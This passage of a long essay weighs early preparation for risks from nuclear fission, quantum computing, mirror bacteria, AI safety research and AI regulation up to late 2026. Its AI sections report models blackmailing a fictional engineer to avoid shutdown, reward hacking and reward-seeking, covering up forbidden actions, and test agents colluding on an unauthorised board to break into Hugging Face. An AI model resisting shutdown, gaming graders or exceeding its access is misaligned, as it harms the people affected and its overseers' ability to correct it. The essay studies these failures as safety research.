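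Wellerstein gives the secrecy campaign more credit, because it created habits and institutions that lasted. The Atomic Energy Act made whole categories of nuclear research secret by default, though even military planners had expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war. Secrecy began as an early safeguard and became entrenched, much as Europe's crop rules did.

Szilard applied for his patent only eleven years before the first atomic bomb, and the secrecy that worked began five years before the bomb. So even nuclear secrecy, the benchmark case, is weak evidence that people can prepare usefully decades ahead.

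### Quantum-safe encryption

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, showed that a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most communications. Such a machine, which nobody was then close to building, would use the behaviour of quantum particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can.

RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that someone has multiplied to make a larger one. Shor's method works as follows for the number 15:

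1. Pick a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7. Divide each of its powers by 15 and list the remainders: 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7 again. The pattern repeats every four steps.
2. Raise 7 to half of that number: 7² = 49.
3. Subtract and add 1 to get 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and for 50 and 15 it is 5. These are the two primes.

A typical RSA key has 617 digits, and a large quantum computer could find the length of its repeating pattern quickly enough to be useful, which no ordinary computer could do. A related method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main kind in use.

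Cryptographers therefore knew from the start what form the threat would take, though not when it would arrive. Shor's algorithm solves the same mathematical problems whether engineers build the quantum computer from trapped atoms or superconducting circuits. In the terms of the nanotechnology example, the chance of having guessed the right form, *f*, was close to 1. Cryptographers could also test replacements before a quantum computer existed, because a new method must resist ordinary computers too, and anyone could start attacking it with those immediately.

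As early as 1978, Robert McEliece published an encryption method that Shor's algorithm does not break. Researchers held the first conference on quantum-safe encryption in 2006, but Korzekwa could not find enough information about it to rate it. Open Quantum Safe, a later project to develop free quantum-safe software, scored 6.80.

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit new quantum-safe methods and attack each other's. It accepted 69 entries as complete. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke the weakest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another leading candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's basic design had gone unbroken for eleven years. These failures did little harm because hardly anyone depended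 on either method yet.

NIST published its first three quantum-safe standards in August 2024. Two rely on lattice problems, such as solving a huge set of equations when every answer is slightly wrong. That April, Yilei Chen had posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten lattice methods, but other researchers found a fatal error within about a week. Researchers still can't rule out an undiscovered quantum attack. The third standard uses different mathematics, and in 2025 NIST chose another backup that doesn't rely on lattices. Many browsers also combine a new method with an old one, so an attacker has to break both.

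Switching to quantum-safe encryption before a capable quantum computer exists makes sense because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, showed that there is a problem if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is how long a message must stay secret, *y* is how long the switch will take and *z* is the time until a capable quantum computer exists. If *x* is 10 years, *y* is 8 and *z* is 15, messages sent in the last three years before the switch is complete will become readable too soon.

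Estimates of *z* depend partly on how large the machine must be. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a typical RSA key would take about 20 million imperfect quantum bits. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million without any change to the machine.

Deployment has been quick where a few companies could arrange it. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large network company, used quantum-safe methods to agree on keys. Signatures, which prove a website's identity, are further behind. One new type takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older kind. The many organisations that issue and check certificates also have to change together, as with other slow protocol upgrades. The US government aims to finish its own switch by 2035.

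Nobody knows yet whether the replacements came in time. But cryptographers had thirty years to work on a problem they could define exactly, and they found several serious mistakes before many people relied on the results. This is a better example of useful early preparation than Szilard's patent.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Cells build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Chemists can already make mirror proteins, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody can make a mirror cell.

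In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one, and published a technical report of about 300 pages. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. They feared the following:

- Many immune defences recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules and might miss a mirror bacterium.
- The body cuts up foreign proteins to help it produce antibodies, but its enzymes can barely cut mirror proteins.
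- Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

A mirror bacterium might therefore spread through people, animals, plants and soil with few natural enemies. If nothing stopped it from growing, it could cause disease without any special ability to do so. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

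The most obvious objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most nutrients are mirror images of the ones it could use. The scientists replied that some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and that engineers could enable the bacterium to use ordinary sugars. Immune defences might also work better than feared, since some of them don't depend on shape. Researchers can safely test parts of the argument by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that can't reproduce. But they can't test a whole mirror bacterium without creating the danger, which makes this case much harder than recombinant DNA, where researchers tested the feared organism by feeding it to mice.

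Others worry about hindering useful research. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has made some of the largest mirror proteins, has argued that mirror organisms are still far out of reach and that people should not confuse them with mirror molecules. The 2024 warning also supported continued work on mirror molecules. The difficult cases lie between molecules and organisms, especially a mirror ribosome, which could make mirror proteins cheaply but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell.

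So far the response has mostly been discussion and advice. Philanthropists have paid for a Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and scientists, funders and officials met in Paris and Manchester in 2025. That year UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which can only advise governments, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells.

The case for halting work towards mirror bacteria is strong even if the danger is unlikely, because almost nobody would lose anything yet, as with the early bans on embryo editing. Chemists can make mirror drugs without the bacteria. The scientists also publicised the danger, whereas Szilard had sought secrecy. Secrecy suited nuclear research because few laboratories could advance it and a hostile government wanted it. Publicity makes more sense when most researchers would stop if they understood the risk, but it also informs the rare person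 who might want to cause harm.

### How many alarms were false?

A fair count of early preparations should include those against dangers that turned out not to exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting. They accepted only four as false alarms.

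In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if it had led to government action and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies, then national ones, then journal articles. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had considered only part of the risk, or the precaution had created a different risk.

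The four false alarms were an expected return of a maize disease, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. That year, a new flu strain infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey and killed one. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate everyone, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the vaccinations led to some deaths.

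A false alarm in this sense can still be a reasonable decision. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 per cent. Officials had reason to put the chance higher, because they believed that every new strain so far had caused a major epidemic. The better criticism is that they barely discussed making the vaccine and storing it while they learned more. That would have preserved some option value, although officials feared they could not distribute the vaccine fast enough.

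Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study's criteria can make even a nonexistent risk look real, for example by treating deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values or a statistical association as proof of cause. The demand for high confidence also favours precaution, because scientists can seldom prove that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Many alarms may therefore never be settled, and any false ones among them will not be counted as false.

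The four false alarms make up about 5 per cent of all the cases, or about 12 per cent if we leave out the unsettled ones. Neither figure measures how often precaution is mistaken in general.

### How cases get onto the lists

Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and lists, several by critics of regulation. Critics presumably chose examples they thought would embarrass regulators, so the small number that proved valid is striking. But the lists leave out unnecessary rules that nobody wrote about and successful precautions that nobody disputed.

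AI Impacts found its leads through internet searches, friends and a bounty for suggestions, a method that favours famous stories. Szilard is famous partly because the bomb worked. If fission had released too few neutrons for a chain reaction, few people would remember his patent, though his reasoning in 1934 would have been the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk's list includes only cases in which scientists or companies did organise themselves, so it has the same weakness as the examples of late success with leaded petrol, CFCs and web encryption.

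Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes Allan Mazur's study of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. The list is helpful here because an earlier researcher compiled it for another purpose. Mazur chose old cases because scientists had since had time to settle many of them. Warnings that reached the press from scientists at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. By that standard, the warning about mirror life deserves more weight than most, but Szilard's 1934 warning would have deserved less, because he was a refugee describing a process nobody had observed.

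## AI safety research begun before language models

Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers knew exactly which calculation they had to defend against, but people who set out to make artificial intelligence safe knew much less about the machine they were preparing for. It could have been a set of hand-written rules, a simulated brain or a program that learned by trial and error. Few expected language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text.

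According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI, which later published Grace's study of Asilomar, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, 22 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute at first meant to build a friendly, self-improving AI itself.

### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should do different kinds of work on dangers that threaten humanity's survival. His main reason to wait was "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and how to tackle it. Somebody might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then discover that another danger mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway.

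Ord also gave four reasons to start early, each of which favours a particular kind of work:

- **Course setting** means checking that the whole effort is going in the right direction. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it needs generalists, every year of delay produces more people with the wrong training.
- **Self-improvement** builds lasting skills or influence. A degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end.
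- **Growth** increases the work people can do later. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of other people's work.
- **Serial depth** matters when steps have to happen in order, as with the floors of a skyscraper. If a solution needs ten discoveries, each building on the last and taking two years, a huge team hired five years before the deadline will not finish.

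Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He concluded that people should concentrate on the first three for the next decade and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He thought it quite plausible that doing such research now was worth less than a tenth as much as doing it later. He allowed some exceptions, since early research can show whether a danger is credible and attract academics to the subject.

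This advice depended on there being plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. But the timing of a distant technology is also hard to predict, and anyone who had put off research until the 2030s would have missed the years in which companies worked out how to train language models.

### Three early bets

Around 2014, MIRI's researchers concentrated on the mathematics of ideal agents. They studied how a perfectly rational machine would make decisions, such as whether to trust a more capable successor, and hoped the answers would apply to any sufficiently advanced AI. The theory still relied on a guess about the technology's form, which was that advanced AI would consistently pursue a definite goal.

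One of their problems was how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. If a machine scores 10 for finishing a job and 0 if someone switches it off first, it can score higher by disabling the switch. If its designers also award it 10 for being switched off, it gains nothing by resisting, but it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working. If they award it 11, it scores highest by getting itself switched off. MIRI's researchers and a colleague at Oxford analysed schemes like these in 2015 and found none that fully worked. They called the property they wanted "corrigibility", meaning that a machine accepts correction. Collingridge used the word more broadly.

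*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) began with the machine learning of its own time. Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper dealt mostly with systems that learn from labelled examples or by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score. It used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

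| Problem | The cleaning robot | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Some have attacked real computer systems |
| Reward hacking | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess | Some cheat on coding tests |
| Scalable oversight | Cannot ask the owner about every object it might throw away | People struggle to check long or difficult answers |
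| Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | A small concern while models only read text, but a larger one once they learn by operating computers |
| Distributional shift | Uses office habits on a factory floor | Safety training from conversations can fail when a model acts on its own |

The paper's proposed solutions were more tentative. To prevent side effects, designers could penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then also try to stop people from changing them. Designers could limit the robot's influence, but under one standard measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence.

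Two of the same researchers then helped to develop a method for the oversight problem. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach programs tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily define, such as a backflip. Scoring every movement by hand would take far too long, so they did the following:

1. A program controls a simulated robot or plays a video game, and a person watches pairs of clips lasting a second or two.
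2. The person picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. The first program trains to score well with the reward model, while the person goes on comparing new clips.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of *a* and *b*, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability *e*ᵃ ÷ (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ). The probability is 73 per cent if the first clip scores 1 point higher, and 95 per cent if it scores 3 points higher. When people's choices differ from the predictions, the researchers' software adjusts the reward model to make those choices more likely.

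People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the backflip. They had to keep supplying new comparisons during training, or the program could exploit mistakes in the reward model. The method assumed that the system could learn from rewards and that people could recognise good behaviour, and both assumptions also held for language models.

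### What happened when language models arrived

OpenAI began applying preference training to text in 2019. In its 2022 InstructGPT study, people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with much the same method.

It worked less well when models began to act as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In Anthropic's tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. The good behaviour learned there did not carry over to work as an agent. This is the distributional shift that the 2016 paper had described.

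The obvious remedy, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. It fell almost to zero when the researchers trained the model to advise *users* facing ethical dilemmas, although those examples looked much less like the test. This training also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit more than training on examples that resembled the test did.

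Another experiment used documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, along with stories about admirable AIs. These cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Nobody could have developed such remedies in 2014, because they work only on a system that learns from stories and arguments. The nearsightedness Ord describes therefore applied strongly to the solutions but much less to the problem, which researchers had described correctly before they had the right kind of system to study.

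Reward hacking also appeared in language models, along with a subtler problem that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model may behave well only because it expects the grader, the program that scores its answers, to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can detect this from behaviour alone.

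The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs about what the grader rewarded. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. For the other copy, they swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders preferred. They gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

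| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version also followed the grader more closely on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, the results changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any new document. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run and doesn't show how the finished product behaved.

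MIRI's mathematics has been much less useful so far. Companies do not use its theorems to train language models, and from late 2018 MIRI kept much of its new research private, so few outsiders could build on it. In 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time.

MIRI's warning about shutdown seems to have held up better. In the blackmail tests, some models wrote that being shut down would stop them from achieving their goal, which is the reasoning the theory predicts. But Kutasov and colleagues think the models were largely continuing a dramatic story, as they had learned to do from science fiction. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. MIRI may therefore have been right about the behaviour but partly wrong about its cause, which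 affects the choice of remedy.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks work internally, also began before language models, mostly with programs that recognise images. Anthropic's team long aimed to fully explain a network's mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now focuses more on research that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need other ways to monitor them. The team also has to investigate real misbehaviour, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

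This is roughly what Ord's framework recommends once a danger is close, but the teams may have given up on the longer project too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks were hopelessly tangled. In the last layer of one famous image network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent were. If the hypothesis is correct, fully explaining a network may be more achievable than most researchers thought.

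### Leaving the problems to later AI

Ord noted that safety research might be easier with tools built later. Those tools may include AIs that do research, and *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) relies heavily on them in a plan for making advanced AI safe. If AI can soon do years of human research in a few weeks, much of the research people did slowly in 2015 was a poor use of their time.

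There is now some evidence for this view. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set up Claude-based agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

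But the agents worked on problems that researchers already knew how to measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the study, calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging". If no test can expose a wrong answer, people have to judge the AI's work themselves, and they may approve work that is persuasive but wrong. A reward-seeking AI would be especially risky here, since it would produce whatever its judges were likely to approve. Having a second AI check the work helps only if people have reason to trust that AI.

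People need to at least partly solve oversight before they can safely hand the rest to AI. They could reasonably have left designing better training examples to later AI, but not working out how to tell whether an AI's research is honest. They may also have little time to work this out if AI becomes a capable researcher shortly before it becomes dangerous. In that case, serial depth is a stronger reason to start early than Ord supposed.

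### Did preference training speed up commercial AI?

Critics argue that preference training did harm by making language models easier to sell. Without it, GPT-3 often continued a question with more questions instead of answering it. ChatGPT followed instructions well enough for the public to use it, and its release set off a race between companies. If that race left less time for slower research, preference training did a lot of harm that its developers could not have discovered through their experiments with robots.

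The charge is plausible, but it is hard to say how much difference the 2017 work made. Christiano and colleagues list many earlier studies of learning from human ratings, so someone else would probably have scaled up the idea. OpenAI also improved GPT-3 considerably just by training it on example answers people had written. And ChatGPT was free and had a simple chat window, which must account for some of its popularity. Preference training probably brought the boom forward, though more likely by months than many years.

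The movement's growth had a similar side effect, in that some of its members founded leading companies in the industry they worried about. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, both as part of its work on AI safety. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Ord had warned that fast growth might change a movement's core values, but he did not mention that its members might found such companies.

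### The five tests

Reward hacking, poor oversight and distributional shift, all predicted by early safety research, are now everyday problems with language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases and finds that the list captures part of what goes wrong but neglects the social setting in which people use AI. It is too soon to judge the larger prediction that advanced AI could escape human control with disastrous results.

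Expecting these failures was reasonable because simple learning programs already exploited badly chosen scores. Studying ideal agents in 2014 was also reasonable, since nobody knew which design would succeed, but expecting the results to apply to every design was less reasonable.

The plans required few resources compared with the harm they addressed. Almost any plan looks worthwhile by that comparison, as with the rules for self-replicating machines. An assessment of preference training should also count any dangerous acceleration of AI development as a downside, and nobody can yet say how large that acceleration was.

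Preference training clearly achieved its immediate aim of getting programs to do things that people can recognise but not define. The 2016 list gave later researchers a common set of problems, although they might have found the same ones by using language models. No one knows whether any of this has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

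Today's methods would help much less against a disaster that needs to happen only once than against small, repeated harms. If training cut a model's rate of misbehaviour to 1 per cent, and the model had a hundred independent chances to do something irreversible, the probability of at least one disaster would still be about 63 per cent.

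## When to regulate AI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. This behaviour resembles the reward hacking that safety researchers had described ten years earlier.

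Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but that the models discounted evidence to the contrary.

The information problem is largely solved for attacks that AI agents make on outsiders without being told to. Regulators no longer have to guess whether agents can do this, and the harm is familiar because security engineers have dealt with break-ins for decades.

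The problem is much further from being solved for the worst dangers. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

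Careful experiments also take time. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) watched 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory and found that AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the core tasks. But the models dated from mid-2025, so by publication the result was already a poor guide to the newest ones. Experts can name the worst dangers, such as engineered diseases or AI that escapes human control, but they disagree widely about how likely these dangers are.

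### How entrenched AI is

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Dependence at work is harder to measure. Gallup found in late 2025 that 45 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 10 per cent used it daily. Software companies depend on it far more. AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt (October 2026), although humans still need to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

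Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and equipment for AI. Investors who have paid for a data centre will resist rules that leave it idle. But communities can still refuse new ones, and in November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures.

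Some parts of the technology remain easy to change. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can retrain it, add a filter or withdraw it from every user at once. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and nobody had to replace any equipment. People can also switch chatbots in a minute, so they depend on AI in general more than on any one model. A ban on chatbots would now be very hard to pass, but lawmakers still have plenty of room to regulate how chatbots behave.

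By contrast, no later law can recall a model that has been openly released, just as no treaty could recall CFCs already in the air. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a company publishes the weights, people can copy them, remove the safety training and keep the result indefinitely. The best open models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wants to keep a new capability from becoming widely available may have only those months to act.

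### Is AI like earlier technologies?

Vermeer compares AI with four technologies people have often proposed as models for governing it. The last column of this table applies the same questions to AI in late 2026.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
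| Hard to enter the field? | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | Yes for the best models, no for adapting open ones |
| Physical items that governments can control? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for chips and data centres, no for published weights |

Vermeer suggests that nuclear-style controls would suit AI if it were dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors could monitor. If dangerous AI were cheap and easy to build, shared norms among researchers, like those in genetic engineering, might work better. Both descriptions are now partly true, since only a few companies can train the most capable models but thousands of people can modify open ones.

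US export rules failed to stop encryption software from spreading, partly because free-speech law protected people who published it. Controls on AI model weights could fail too, since weights are also files that people can copy. Vermeer advises against any policy that depends heavily on controlling such files.

AI also changes faster than the earlier technologies did. Chemists took 46 years to discover the harm from CFCs. An AI model first beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network in April 2026, and by December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The later test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Even so, a regulator who took a year to respond to the April result would be far behind the technology.

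Rules for AI are harder to target because it has so many uses. Lead in petrol had one purpose, so governments could remove it without affecting much else. The same AI model can mark essays, screen job applicants and look for security flaws, so a limit on the model affects all of these uses. But laws already cover most of these activities. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman argues that existing human rights and product liability law can deal with many of the ordinary harms if courts and regulators apply it.

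AI has unusually few leading developers, probably fewer than the few dozen companies that made CFCs. That should make control easier. But the AI developers are in rival countries, and they know much more about their models than any regulator does. As Chesterman points out, they also decide what to build, how quickly to build it, what safeguards to include and when to release it.

### Europe's early law

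The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use. It would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. "High-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, would face strict requirements, and most others few or none.

This scheme suited programs built for one job, but a language model has many uses. The governments and the European Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models before the final version appeared in July 2024. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

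Companies can show that they comply with the high-risk rules by following official technical standards, which the Commission requested in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updates, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, two months after most high-risk rules had been due to apply.

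In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that would cover software that analyses CVs, evaluates exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Parliament approved the final package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The package entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

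| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material; some older systems must begin marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
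| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys, originally due in August 2027 |

Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that fewer systems count as high-risk, and moved AI in machinery under separate rules. Companies must still help their staff understand AI but no longer have to ensure a particular level of understanding.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* presents the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to allow innovation. The paper emphasizes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision. But the amended Act gives governments until August 2027 to set these up, a year later than planned. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects that the Act demands too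 much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly provided more time.

The drafters of 2021 wrongly guessed what form AI would take. The high-risk rules at the centre of their plan are still not in force, though the chapter that lawmakers added after ChatGPT's release is. But the law was easier to amend than Europe's rules on engineered crops, taking eight months rather than the eight years needed to replace those rules. The amendments included delays, but they also made the law tougher by adding the ban on sexual images after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok.

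The delay gives companies 16 more months to put CV-screening software on the market under an exemption from the rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Most software changes often, so many systems will eventually lose the exemption, but it gives companies a reason to leave old designs alone.

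### American states and Washington

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

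These laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing, so a mistake in them should be fairly easy to correct. But their thresholds will quickly become outdated. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, cite an estimate that the computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, it would grow from Europe's threshold to California's in only about 18 months.

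Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so lasting change would need Congress or the courts.

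The most serious attempt in Congress came in June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the leading developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

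There is a good case for one national rule, because models cross state borders and regular audits could reveal more than California's disclosures. But Congress might block the states and then fail to keep its own rules up to date. At the current rate, METR's time horizons would double ten times in three years, an increase of about a thousandfold. The trend is unlikely to hold that exactly, but three years is still a long time to freeze rules in this field.

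The dispute was still going on at the end of November 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. States can also use older laws. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

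### Act now or wait for evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote for an international group of governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to protect people. The dilemma is close to Collingridge's but puts more emphasis on how fast AI can change. The report does not recommend a policy, but many people who want early rules rely on its reasoning.

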